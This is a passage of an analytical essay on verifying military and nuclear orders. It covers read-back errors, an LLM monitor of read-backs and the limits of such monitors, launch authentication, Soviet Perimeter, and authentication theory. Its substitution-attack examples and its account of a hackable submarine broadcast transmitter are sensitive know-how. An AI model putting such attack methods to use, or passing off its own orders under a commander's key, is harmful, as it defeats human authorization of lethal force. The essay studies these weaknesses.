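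Omissions matter because a controller cannot check what the pilot does not repeat. In the 1996 study, pilots fully read back only 60% of messages. By 2004 the figure had risen to more than 82% in a sample of approach traffic studied by Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix.

All of this evidence is civil, and it is hard to know whether error rates on a battlefield would be higher or lower. Gunfire, jamming and fear presumably make people mishear more often. But an observer who has called for shells near his own company has a strong reason to listen carefully, and he usually talks to only one or two guns or aircraft, while an air traffic controller may have a dozen flights on the frequency. It seems reasonable to expect that some misheard digits get through on a battlefield, but unwise to apply any of the civil percentages there.

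Software could catch some of the errors that people miss. According to *Lessons Learned in ATCO2*, one combination of methods detected 81% of wrong read-backs in recordings from Icelandic en route airspace. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, used a large language model to compare instructions with read-backs and reached 91% accuracy on partly artificial data. Because real errors are so rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones. If 80 of 10,000 read-backs are wrong, a system that catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the correct ones will produce 72 real alarms and 496 false ones. A busy controller may start to ignore such a system.

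Even a perfect monitor of this sort would share the weakness of the read-back itself. SCOPE takes the controller's instruction and the pilot's read-back as its inputs, so it cannot independently tell whether the instruction was wrong. Sending instructions to the cockpit as text has a similar limit. Lennertz and colleagues expected text to eliminate read-back errors but noted that a controller could still send a clearance by accident and a pilot could still misread one.

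A correct read-back does not guarantee correct action either. In the 1996 recordings, one pilot repeated the right radio frequency and then dialled the wrong one.

### The strike near Kandahar, December 2001

On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb close to U.S. Special Forces and their Afghan allies, who were fighting the Taliban north of Kandahar. The bomb landed about 100 metres from the troops' position, killing three Americans and injuring 19, according to *Third U.S. Service Member Succumbs to 'Friendly Fire' Wounds* (Rhem, 2001), an article by the Pentagon's press service. *Defense Department Report, December 5*, a summary of that day's Pentagon briefing, adds that the bomb killed five Afghan opposition fighters.

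The usual explanation comes from a press report a few months later, which the blog post *friendly fire deaths traced to dead battery* (2002) quotes. An Air Force controller was using a satellite-navigation receiver to calculate the coordinates of a Taliban outpost for the bomber. He changed the battery without realizing that the receiver would restart showing its own coordinates, which reportedly went to the B-52.

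This account is plausible, but it comes from an unnamed senior defence official. When the report appeared, U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, had still not explained how the coordinates got mixed up or who had relayed the American position to the bomber. It is therefore unclear exactly what the controller transmitted and whether the crew read it back. In the press report, the bomb landed on a command post that the Americans and Afghans occupied, but the Pentagon said it landed about 100 metres from the troops. The controller may have been standing some way from the others, or the first reports may have been imprecise.

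If the official was right, a read-back would probably not have prevented the strike. The crew would have repeated the coordinates, the controller would have looked at his receiver, and the digits would have matched. He might have caught the mistake by comparing the coordinates with a map or his own known position. The crew might have caught it if they had a current list of friendly troop positions.

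The observer misread his map, whereas the controller near Kandahar apparently passed on a number from his receiver. Read-back would confirm both men's coordinates, as it would coordinates generated by an AI system. The receiver may not even have been faulty. By the official's account, it worked as programmed and gave a real position in the proper format, so neither the controller nor the crew would have seen anything odd in the digits.

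## Nuclear launch orders and the question of who decided, 1960s to today

The B-52 crew near Kandahar received coordinates, which they could at least have compared with a map. The crew of an American nuclear missile bunker would receive only the number of a war plan. They would enter it at a console, and each missile would take its target from a list already in its memory. The message would not include the president's reasons for the strike or whether an enemy had attacked first.

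Much of the procedure is secret, and public accounts draw on military publications, retired officers and, above all, the work of Bruce Blair. According to Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*, Blair was a launch officer from 1972 to 1974 for Minuteman missiles, which the Air Force keeps in underground silos. He later studied nuclear command at Princeton and campaigned for limits on the president's power to launch first, until his death in 2020. He knew the system well but wanted to change it, and some of the most striking claims about it come from him alone.

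### From the president to the launch crew

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase, the "football", which contains a short list of prepared strikes. To order one, the president joins a secure conference with advisers and the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room.

The advisers may object, but the president does not need their consent. In *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2017) concluded that the secretary of defense does not have to approve the order, although some official documents seem to imply otherwise. A 2015 Air Force publication describes the order passing from the president through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the forces, and William Perry, a former secretary of defense, confirmed that the secretary is not in the chain of command.

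The war room has to check that it is talking to the president. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes how the duty officer reads out a sequence of letters and the president gives the right response from a laminated card, the "biscuit". Like the infantry's challenge and reply, this shows that the speaker has the card. Knight-Boyle relates that Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months, and that Ronald Reagan's went into a hospital bin after the attempt on his life in 1981 and the FBI recovered them. A thief would presumably also have to sound like the president to people who know him. But the card cannot show whether the president is sober or understands the option he is choosing.

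If the reply is right, the war room turns the order into an emergency action message. The message is reportedly only about 150 characters long and contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and codes that unlock the weapons. The war room sends it over several channels directly to submarine, bomber and missile bunker crews a couple of minutes after the president's decision.

Each crew keeps sealed authenticators, which are cards with secret codes, in a locked safe. The crew opens the safe and compares the codes on the card with those in the message. If they match, the crew can be fairly confident that the message comes from a command centre that holds the codes. In 1974, theorists began to study mathematically how well such codes resist forgery.

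Launch crews who find a matching code are supposed to conclude that the order came from the president. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, writes that they do assume this, although only the war room and its alternates, such as Strategic Command in Omaha, hold the codes in the order. The crew receives nothing from the president's card, so it has to trust that an officer at the Pentagon challenged the president and got the right reply, much as the battalion has to trust the brigade's operator. Crews could check for themselves that the order came from the president if the president alone held a code that every crew could verify, although each possible successor would need one too.

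### Two officers, two keys

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes what would have happened next at Delta One, a Minuteman bunker in South Dakota, now part of a historic site. Two officers would have verified the message, taken two keys from a small red safe, and strapped themselves into their chairs. They would then have read the launch codes to each other letter by letter and turned the keys in unison. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. The missiles would still not have launched without a second vote from another bunker or an airborne command post.

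This two-person rule stops a single officer from launching missiles alone, and it helps catch misreadings. It adds no evidence about where the order came from, because both officers compare the same message with the same card. The rule does not apply to the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

The rule also gives crews little power to veto a launch. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews' votes launch them all. The missiles would launch even if six of the ten officers refused, as long as the other four made up two complete crews. If each officer independently had a one in five chance of refusing, a crew would vote to launch 64% of the time, and at least two of the five crews would do so about 94% of the time. Even one vote may be enough. In *Mad Fiction*, a review of a book on nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) says that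 a single crew's vote launches the whole squadron after a delay of at least 30 minutes, unless another surviving crew vetoes it.

This arrangement makes military sense because an attack might have killed most of the crews. But an officer who doubts an order cannot expect to stop the launch by refusing to turn the key. A submarine launch reportedly requires four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer.

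### Codes that unlock the weapons

A crew uses the authenticator to judge whether an order is genuine, while an unlock code enables the weapon itself. A crew could break the rules and act on an order that had failed authentication, but if the missiles need an unlock code that the crew does not have, turning the keys will do nothing.

For years, Minuteman crews had authenticators but no real unlock code. Blair (2015) maintains that until 1977 the panel that enabled the missiles had to be set to eight zeros, which every crew knew. The Air Force, however, told Congress that crews had never used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair's account rests on documents as well as his memory. The 1973 technical manual shows the switches set to 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else, whereas the 1978 checklist did.

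According to its official history for 1977, the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missiles, wanted to let one officer sleep during a shift, so it had to make sure the other could not launch alone. It took the enable code out of the bunkers and arranged to send it to crews in the emergency action message. The Pentagon did not finish fitting coded locks to submarine missiles until 1997.

Blair also told the journalist Ron Rosenbaum that while on duty he had worked out how to launch a whole wing of missiles without authorization. Rosenbaum, who wrote about Blair in Slate in 2011, gives the number of missiles as 200 in one place and 150 in another. The claim is plausible for a time when the code was eight zeros, but it rests on Blair's word.

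An unlock code can also remain valid after the president reverses the decision to release it. Blair and colleagues imagine a president who orders a small nuclear strike while leaving the White House by helicopter. He may worry about losing contact and approve backup strikes too, perhaps by releasing a universal code that unlocks every missile. The crews could then launch further strikes without the president authenticating again. If he changes his mind an hour later, the codes will still work. Replacing them often takes a full day at a missile base, and some submarines may need days or weeks to return to port.

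### Orders without a president

During much of the Cold War, someone other than the president could issue a genuine launch order. Knight-Boyle describes instructions that Dwight Eisenhower approved in 1959, which allowed certain commanders to authorize the use of nuclear weapons in response to a major attack if they could not reach him in time. Standing orders in force from 1957 to 1968 called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, regardless of which of the two had attacked.

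In October 1968, Lyndon Johnson revised those orders at his advisers' unanimous urging. Later presidents reduced advance authority further, and the last formal delegation, for low-yield weapons in air defence, seems to have ended in 1992. A missile crew that received a valid order in 1965 could not have told whether Johnson had chosen to launch or a general was following instructions Johnson had inherited. Either way, the codes would have matched and the order would have been authorized.

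### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to become a Minuteman launch officer. He had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam and expected a promotion. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, an extract from a newspaper article, reports that Hering asked his instructor after class how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He had assumed that checks prevented one man from ordering a nuclear attack on a whim.

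The Air Force removed Hering from the course, holding that he had no need to know how anyone would establish that a launch order was lawful. Hering told a board of inquiry that his oath as an officer required him to carry out only lawful orders. "I do have a need to know, because I am a human being", he said in an interview. The board recommended his discharge, and after two years of appeals he had to leave. He drove long-haul trucks, then worked as a counsellor for the Salvation Army, and volunteered for a year on a suicide crisis line. Decades later he told Rosenbaum that he had felt shame, although he thought he had acted properly, and that he would ask the question again.

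The account of the conversation with the instructor appears to come from Hering himself. Wellerstein, who used a journal Hering kept in 1973, helped the makers of a radio programme try to establish exactly what Hering had asked. The outcome is better documented. The *New York Times* reported the board's recommendation, and the record of 1976 congressional hearings on the president's authority included a magazine article about the case.

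Hering's exact words matter because whether an order is lawful and whether the president is sane are different questions. A sane president can give an unlawful order, and a disturbed one can order a strike that lawyers have already approved. The crew cannot answer either question by checking the codes. The honest answer to Hering would have been that he could not tell from the message and would have to rely on the people around the president.

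In 1974 the secretary of defense, James Schlesinger, reportedly told military officers to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a launch order from Richard Nixon. Schlesinger apparently had much the same worry as Hering, but he was senior enough to act on it. His instruction was legally dubious, though, and officers would not have been obliged to follow it.

### Should launch crews judge an order?

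One argument against letting crews judge launch orders is that it could weaken deterrence, since an enemy who believed American crews would debate whether to retaliate might see a first strike as less dangerous. Another is that time is short, because a missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive within 15 minutes and destroy the silos before their missiles had left. Strategic Command therefore treats the crews' response as part of the system's reliability. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01 Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing* describes the measure as how likely a crew is to get a genuine launch message and then do everything needed to release a weapon, so a crew that stopped to ask Hering's question would count as a failure.

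Civilian control is the other main reason. The Air Force publication that Wellerstein found calls the use of nuclear weapons a political rather than military decision. An officer allowed to overrule an elected president who wants to launch might also feel entitled to overrule one who refuses to. Blair wanted stronger checks on presidents, but he too thought relying on officers to disobey could undermine civilian control.

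However, American officers have a legal duty to refuse unlawful orders, and a crew cannot perform that duty if it cannot judge the order. It will carry out any order with the right codes, including one from a president who is drunk or has misunderstood a false alarm. Wellerstein expects that officers would find a way to avoid carrying out a plainly mad order. He is less confident that they would stop a rash one that arrived in the right format, and he argues against relying on the system to break down at the right moment.

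The deterrence argument seems strong for retaliation but much weaker for a first strike, because an hour's delay will usually do little harm if no missiles are on their way. A crew underground cannot tell which situation it is in, so even a conscientious crew is a poor judge. Officers further up the chain of command, who can see the warning data and speak to the president, are better placed to judge.

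General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that these officers would ask a president who called without warning to explain himself, and would have to refuse an illegal order. Blair was less reassured, because the war room sends the order straight to the crews, and if Strategic Command objected after that, its message to stop would almost certainly arrive too late. The two views are compatible, since Kehler was describing the conversation before the order goes out. Together they suggest that an objection has to come during that conversation to stop a launch. The message the crew receives contains no record of the conversation.

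Under an apparent attack, according to Blair, the president might get a 30-second briefing on the options and then have six minutes or less to decide. General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, called the system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, was not very worried about a president who went mad in peacetime, but saw little protection against one who was erratic in a war. A president in that position would choose from options that planners had drawn up and lawyers had reviewed, like a commander with a staff recommendation but with far less time to question it.

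Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed adding the secretary of defense and the attorney general to the chain for a first strike. The secretary would confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Blair thought this one of the strongest proposals of its kind, provided that the legal review was more than a formality. The proposal would help a missile officer in Hering's position tell a considered order from a rash one only if the message also carried proof that both officials had agreed.

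### The false alert of February 1971

On Saturday, 20 February 1971, at 9:33 a.m. Eastern time, the National Warning Center in Colorado sent an alert to radio and television stations across the United States. The alert worked similarly to an order to nuclear forces. It contained a statement that the president had directed it, an instruction to stop normal broadcasting at once, and the day's code word, "hatefulness".

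Flawn Williams, who worked at a small Chicago television station, later recalled that the staff opened a sealed envelope listing two words for each day, one to start an alert and one to end it. "Hatefulness" was that day's word for starting an alert. The station could not find the announcement it was supposed to broadcast, so it ran part of its usual sign-off message and went off the air.

Nixon had given no order. The centre normally sent a test at about that time on Saturdays, and an operator with 15 years' experience had put the tape for a real emergency into the machine instead of the test tape. The code word correctly showed that the message came from the warning centre. But it could not help Williams tell a real attack from a mistake at the centre, because the same word would have arrived in either case. The timing was better evidence, and so was the normal programming on the other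 Chicago television stations. Williams noticed both, but he also reasoned that an enemy might attack when everyone expected a test.

The centre then struggled to cancel the alert. Its first cancellation had no code word, and a later one repeated "hatefulness", the word for starting an alert. By then Williams and his colleagues suspected that an enemy had taken over the news wires. Blakemore (2017), in *For 40 Minutes in 1971, It Seemed the End Was Near*, reports that staff at the centre could not find the right word and that six attempts to cancel failed. The correct word, "impish", finally went out about 40 minutes after the alert. Hoffbeck (2020), in *False Nuclear Alert Message*, gives 18 minutes, which may be the time to the first cancellation.

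The check had therefore passed a false alert and failed the true corrections. According to Williams, fewer than half of the country's stations checked the code word, and fewer than a tenth went off the air. The WTIC Alumni Site records that WTIC established that the alert was an error and did not switch to emergency programming. Most of the other stations seem to have assumed a mistake or not noticed the message. Their inaction was right that morning but would have been disastrous in a real attack.

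Investigators had the centre move the emergency tape to a desk drawer five feet from the transmitter, a sensible response to a slip that no code word could have caught. A similar slip in the Pentagon's war room would be far more dangerous. If someone there released a real launch message by accident, the two-person rule in the bunkers would not correct the mistake, because every crew would find that its codes matched. The protection has to come from the war room's procedures before it transmits, and little about those is public.

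### The Navy's broadcast flaw

Blair also described a different weakness, one that could have let an outsider into the channel. He wrote in 2014 that a highly classified Pentagon investigation had found a flaw in the network that carried launch orders to Trident missile submarines in the Atlantic. Hackers could have taken remote control of the main radio transmitter. Hot Air's *Why our nuclear weapons can be hacked* (2017) quotes a later article by Blair that places the transmitter in Maine and the discovery in the mid-1990s.

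To launch a missile, a hacker who controlled a transmitter would also have needed codes that matched the authenticators in a submarine's safe. Blair's accounts leave it unclear how a hacker would have obtained them, but such a theft was possible. Christopher Cooke, an officer on a Titan II missile crew, had passed launch codes and attack options to the Soviets, and Blair notes that the rest of the nuclear force used the same ones. If the flaw came to light in the mid-1990s, the Pentagon had not yet finished fitting coded locks to submarine missiles, so on some boats an order that fooled the crew might have been enough to launch one.

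In response, the Navy changed its procedures so that a crew would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order. In the 2017 article, Blair says that crews would first have to verify such an order through a second source. A year later, he wrote that the submarines would surface to confirm it, unless the forces had already gone to a higher state of alert.

All of this comes from Blair, who said he had learned of the discovery from interviews with military officials, whom he does not name. His versions fit together well, but they don't corroborate one another because they all come from him. The change he describes makes sense for submarines, which are hard to find and can wait a long time for orders. Blair says the Air Force did not adopt it for Minuteman crews because they might lose their missiles if they delayed during a surprise attack. If he is right, an unexpected launch order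 would get a second check on a submarine but not in a missile bunker, even though both crews might be looking at the same codes.

### The people inside Perimeter

Soviet planners feared that a sudden attack would kill the leadership before it could order retaliation. Part of their solution was Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand. In a newspaper article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) wrote that the system would allow thousands of warheads to be launched automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of action. He also reported that American intelligence had tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart on 13 November 1984, in what he identified as an exercise of the system.

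Later evidence indicates that people were involved, although "automatically" can suggest otherwise. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains how Perimeter fitted into Soviet command. In peacetime the system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the early-warning network reported an attack, the General Staff would set up a conference call, probably between the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not order a launch. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to retaliate. Podvig is almost certain that the general secretary could not give the order alone, so the Soviet Union seems to have required agreement at the top level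 of command, which the United States does not require.

The preliminary command also gave at least one reserve command post the power to order a launch by itself. The post first had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded and that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Command missiles could then transmit the launch order in flight directly to individual silos, bypassing every headquarters in between, so none of them could question it.

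Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Soviet missile forces, is the best-known witness to what the people at that post could do. West Hawaii Today (2012) credits him with perfecting Perimeter before it went on combat duty in 1985. He told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that the high command had rejected several designs that would have launched without human involvement (*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, 2009). He said that if there were explosions and all communications were broken, the people in the facility "can" launch, stressing the word.

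Thompson accepted that an officer could decide against launching but doubted that many would. The officer would be in a bunker with a few others, seeing every sign that the enemy had just destroyed his country, and he would have a checklist and training in following checklists. The sensor readings and the loss of communications would already have met the conditions for a launch, so he might see little left to decide.

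Yarynich's testimony has some support. Podvig, citing Soviet documents, reports that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode that would be switched on in a crisis after a warning to the adversary. Too few leaders supported the idea, and the system never operated in that mode. The leaders thus kept a person in the chain decades before legislators elsewhere began to require human control of nuclear decisions. But much of what Podvig reports about launch conditions comes from a book by Yarynich, so the two sources are not fully independent. How much freedom the crew had to refuse is unknown.

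Responsibility for a launch through Perimeter would have been divided between the leaders and the crew. The leaders would have decided to let others launch under certain conditions, perhaps without expecting a launch, since the preliminary command was not itself a launch order and the threshold for sending it was not especially high. The crew would have decided that those conditions had been met and, if Yarynich was right, whether to act on them. Blair wrote that the Soviet leadership abhorred delegating launch authority in advance. The preliminary command still looks like a limited form of such delegation, although the leaders would have sent it only once a crisis had begun.

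Perimeter may still exist. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reported in 2009 that it was in place at a lower level of alert, but the report relied on Thompson, who had spoken at length with Yarynich. Podvig thinks the basic Russian procedure has probably stayed the same since Soviet times, though he says some of it may have changed.

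## What an authenticator proves in theory, 1974 to 1992

When the code in a message matches the code on a missile crew's card, the crew concludes that a command centre sent the order. From 1974, mathematicians worked out how often an enemy without the key could produce such a match. In the late 1980s, computer scientists added rules for what a recipient may conclude from a match, which make it easier to see how much else the crew has to assume.

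### The casino owner's problem

The mathematical theory of authentication began with *Codes Which Detect Deception* (1974), in which Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane imagined a casino owner whose manager under-reports the slot machines' takings and keeps the difference. The owner fits each machine with a device that combines the day's takings with a secret key and punches the result on a paper tape. The manager mails the tape to the owner, who can use a copy of the key to recover the takings.

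The manager knows the true takings and how the device works, and he can mail a different tape. If he makes one up, it may be a tape that no sum of money would have produced, and then the owner will catch him. But if he can work out the key from the genuine tape and the true takings, he can encode any sum he likes.

An enemy who controls the radio channel between a commander and a subordinate is in the manager's position. In *Authentication Theory/Coding Theory* (1985), Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gave a general theory of what such an enemy can do. He assumed that the enemy knows everything about the system except which key the commander and subordinate have chosen. In an impersonation attack, the enemy sends a false message when the commander has sent nothing. In a substitution attack, he intercepts a genuine message and sends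 another in its place. Either attack succeeds if the subordinate accepts the enemy's message as genuine and it conveys an order the commander did not give.

Keeping messages secret does not by itself prevent either attack. Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, describes two people who toss a coin in advance to decide whether the sender will say what he means or the opposite. An eavesdropper who hears "buy" learns nothing about what the sender wants, but if he changes the message to "sell", the receiver is certain to do the opposite of what the sender wants.

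A message that deciphers properly need not come from someone with the key, contrary to the claim by Boak, the NSA lecturer. Suppose a brigade enciphers a six-digit grid reference by adding six secret digits to it. All million possible messages then decipher to a grid reference, so proper decipherment doesn't show that the sender had the key. An English sentence enciphered with secret letters is much harder to fake at random, because almost every random string of letters deciphers to gibberish. But an enemy who intercepts the message and knows its original wording can work out the secret letters and use them to encipher a sentence of his own.

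### How well any code can do

Let |S| be the number of orders the commander might give, |M| the number of messages that could arrive, and |E| the number of possible keys. Under any key, the subordinate must accept at least one message for each order. An enemy who picks a message at random therefore has at least this chance of success:

P(impersonation) ≥ |S| / |M|

The guess factors of printed tables are the same kind of chance. The commander can reduce the enemy's chance by making messages longer, so that more of the possible messages are invalid.

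Substitution is harder to prevent because a genuine message reveals something about the key. Let I(M;E) be the number of bits of information about the key that a message reveals. *Strengthening Simmon's bound on impersonation* (1991), which goes on to tighten the result, gives Simmons's bound as

P(impersonation) ≥ 2^(−I(M;E))

To make impersonation difficult, valid messages must depend heavily on the key, but then each one tells an interceptor a lot about it. If the key contains H(E) bits in total, an interceptor still lacks H(E) − I(M;E) of them. He can guess the rest with a probability of at least 2^(−(H(E) − I(M;E))), and a correct guess lets him substitute any order he likes. Multiplying the two bounds gives

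P(impersonation) × P(substitution) ≥ 2^(−H(E)) ≥ 1 / |E|

The enemy will choose the attack with the better odds, so his chance of success is at least 1/√|E|. Simmons credits this bound to Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane, who found it under slightly narrower conditions. To hold the chance of success for either attack to 1 in 1,000, the sender and receiver need at least a million possible keys, or about 20 secret bits, for a single message.

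Simmons gives a small code that does as well as the bounds allow. The sender adds "Hi" or "Lo" to "Buy" or "Sell". Two secret coin tosses, one for each instruction, fix the correct endings. With four keys, four messages and two instructions, both bounds come to one half. An impersonator who sends "Buy-Hi" has an even chance of being right. An enemy who intercepts "Buy-Hi" learns the result of the first toss but nothing about the second, so he has an even chance of choosing the right ending for "Sell".

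### Two orders and the number 337

Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* has an example of a code that is strong against impersonation but useless against substitution. A commander can send one of two orders, "Attack Russia" or "Attack China", as a number from 000 to 999. The key has two parts. The first determines which order is even and which is odd. The second is the remainder a genuine message leaves when divided by 337.

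Suppose an even number means "Attack Russia" and the secret remainder is 12. Only three numbers leave that remainder: 012, 349 and 686. The commander can send 012 or 686 for Russia, and 349 for China. An enemy who sends a number without knowing the key has a 1 in 337 chance of hitting the right remainder, and he will not know which order he has given.

If he intercepts 012, however, he can add 337 and send 349. Adding 337 leaves the remainder unchanged, and because 337 is odd, it turns an even number into an odd one. The subordinate will certainly accept the new message and attack the other country. The enemy does not need to learn the key. He only needs to know which order the commander gave if he cares which country ends up as the target. (If he adds 674 instead, the subordinate accepts 686 and still attacks Russia, which Simmons would not count as a deception.)

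Anderson's code has 674 keys and uses nearly all of its key material to stop impersonation. By the square-root bound, the better of the enemy's two attacks on a code with that many keys must succeed at least 1 time in 26. A simpler code almost exactly meets this bound by giving each order its own secret letter, so that the commander sends "Attack Russia, G" or "Attack China, T". There are 676 possible pairs of letters, and an impersonator has a 1 in 26 chance of guessing the right letter for his order. An enemy who intercepts the G learns nothing about the T, so his chance of substituting the other order is also 1 in 26. Unlike Anderson's code, this one doesn't hide which country the commander has chosen, but with practically the same amount of secret material it reduces the enemy's best chance of success from certainty to about 4%.

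The American forces had a practical way to prevent substitution. Simmons describes a common procedure in which the sender and receiver hold matching sealed packets from the NSA, each containing the same random symbols. The sender opens one packet, adds the symbols to the message and enciphers them together, so that the symbols affect all of the resulting text. The receiver deciphers it, opens the matching packet and compares the symbols. An enemy cannot cut the symbols off a genuine message and attach them to a false one, as he could with letters that an operator reads out in clear. This method requires the whole message to be secret.

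Modern ciphers can do better than the square-root bound as long as the enemy's computers are too slow to break them. Simmons considered a one-word message protected by DES, the American standard cipher of the time, with 2^56 keys. By the bound, no code with that many keys can keep the chance of success below about four in a billion for both attacks. An enemy who intercepted one message could in principle try every key until he found the one that fitted, and then forge with near certainty. In 1987 that took too much computation, so in practice he could do little better than guess at random, with about a 1 in 10^19 chance of success. Computers are now fast enough to try every DES key, and newer ciphers use much longer keys.

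### Deriving a belief in an order

The bounds deal with false messages, while *A Logic of Authentication*, first published by Burrows, Abadi and Needham in 1989, sets out what a recipient can conclude from a message that passes. They were studying how computers exchange keys over a network, but a "principal" in their logic can be a person, a computer or a service, so the logic applies equally well to a battalion and its brigade.

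The logic uses a few terms with fixed meanings:

- P sees X: P has received a message containing X and can read it.
- P said X: P sent a message containing X at some time, perhaps long ago.
- P believes X: P may act as though X is true.
- P controls X: P is an authority on X, and others should trust P about it.
- fresh(X): nobody sent X in a message before the present exchange.
- P ↔ᴷ Q: K is a good key for P and Q, known only to them and to those they trust.
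- {X}ᴷ: X enciphered under K.

The message-meaning rule identifies the sender. If P believes that it shares a good key with Q, and sees something enciphered under that key, it can believe that Q once said it:

P believes (P ↔ᴷ Q), P sees {X}ᴷ ⟹ P believes (Q said X)

The freshness rule, which Burrows and colleagues call nonce verification, lets P move from what Q once said to what Q believes now:

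P believes fresh(X), P believes (Q said X) ⟹ P believes (Q believes X)

The jurisdiction rule lets P adopt the belief of someone entitled to settle the matter:

P believes (Q controls X), P believes (Q believes X) ⟹ P believes X

Suppose brigade (H) orders its battalion (B) to move. The logic works with statements, so let X be "the battalion's orders are to reach the ridge by nightfall". Brigade enciphers X together with the time (T) and sends the result. The battalion can then reason as follows.

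| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B believes (B ↔ᴷ H) | Assumption: the key is good |
| 2 | B believes fresh(T) | Assumption: the time is current |
| 3 | B believes (H controls X) | Assumption: this brigade commands the battalion |
| 4 | B sees {T, X}ᴷ | The message arrives |
| 5 | B believes (H said (T, X)) | Message meaning, from 1 and 4 |
| 6 | B believes fresh(T, X) | Anything with a fresh part is fresh, from 2 |
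| 7 | B believes (H believes (T, X)) | Freshness, from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | B believes (H believes X) | X is part of what H believes in 7 |
| 9 | B believes X | Jurisdiction, from 3 and 8 |

The first three lines cover the battalion's questions about the key, the age of the order and the sender's right to give it. The logic covers whether the text is intact by assuming that nobody can alter an enciphered message unnoticed. No line deals with who worked out the order.

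If the battalion cannot make the second assumption, the proof stops at line 5. The battalion then knows that brigade once gave this order, but that may have been last week. Burrows and colleagues found this gap in a draft of X.509, an international standard for signed messages. The draft suggested that the recipient in one exchange need not check the time. Burrows and colleagues showed how an intruder could replay an old message and then trick its original sender into signing the reply that made it look recent.

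A false initial assumption is more dangerous because the proof can still be completed with no sign of error. SOE could have derived every line about the messages it received from Lauwers, although the Germans had his code too. Nothing in the logic would reveal this. Burrows and colleagues did not try to handle untrustworthy principals or leaked secrets.

Line 7 also needs care because it follows from the logic's requirement that principals believe whatever they send. This is harmless for a computer that has just generated a key and announces that the key is good. But a brigade's radio operator may have no opinion about the ridge, and its commander may not have read the order. "Brigade believes X" can then only mean that the headquarters has committed itself to the order. Abadi and Tuttle later tried to clarify the logic's meaning in *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication*. They thought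 the logic had exposed serious errors in published protocols but had also caused some confusion.

Burrows and colleagues came closest to addressing authorship when they described another flaw in X.509. A sender could encipher private data for the recipient and then sign the enciphered block. The signature therefore gave no evidence that the signer knew what the block contained. An intruder could intercept someone else's message, remove the signature and sign the block himself without being able to read it. The simplest remedy they proposed was to sign the data before enciphering it. The signer's equipment must then have the readable text, but a commander could still sign an order without reading it.

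### Who speaks for the commander

The derivation treats brigade as a single principal, but the battalion only ever receives a radio signal. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) provided a way to connect the two. It observed that a person can make a statement to a computer only through a channel, such as a wire or a key that successfully deciphers a message. The recipient then has to work out whom the channel speaks for.

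In their theory, A speaks for B, written A ⇒ B, if A's saying something is enough for others to take it that B says it too. The relation can form a chain. For the battalion, it might be

key ⇒ radio section ⇒ brigade headquarters ⇒ brigade commander

If every link holds, a message authenticated with the key counts as a statement by the commander. Lampson and colleagues also include a handoff rule, which lets anyone appoint another to speak for them. The commander makes such an appointment when he lets the headquarters issue orders in his name, and an officer who signs "For the Commander" relies on it.

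The first link depends on who has the key, since anyone who knows a shared key, including an enemy with a copy, can produce a valid authenticator. The other links depend on discipline inside the headquarters. The recipient cannot check any of this by examining the message.

Even if every link holds, "the commander says this" means less than it would in ordinary English. Lampson and colleagues warn that a principal who says something in their sense "may not be present and may never have seen" the statement. Others may proceed as though the principal had made it. A commander can therefore say something while asleep, if his staff issue an order in his name. This is a sensible rule for deciding whether to obey an order, but it is not evidence of how the order came about.

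The theory has a separate notation for quotation, "A | B says s", which means that A says that B says s. Lampson and colleagues note that A could be mistaken or lying. An American launch order is a quotation of this kind, in which the war room quotes the president. The false alert of February 1971 was another, in which the warning centre misquoted him.

Lampson and colleagues also wanted to record the machines that a request had passed through. They suggested that a system might report a request as coming from "Abadi working through a remote machine" rather than just from Abadi. "B for A" stands for B acting on A's behalf, and "A as P" can stand for a machine running a particular program. An army could use these labels for an AI planning system by giving it its own key, so that the battalion would see that an order came from the planning system acting for the commander.

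Such a label would be useful when it appeared, but its absence would prove little. A captain could remove it, perhaps without meaning to, by copying the system's text into an ordinary message and sending it under the headquarters' key.

### Identical messages from different authors

Suppose a brigade commander studies the map and decides to send the battalion to the ridge. A captain types the order, and the radio section sends it under the brigade's key at 1800. Suppose instead that an AI system chooses the ridge and writes the same words, and the captain passes them to the radio section without much thought. The radio section sends them under the same key at the same time.

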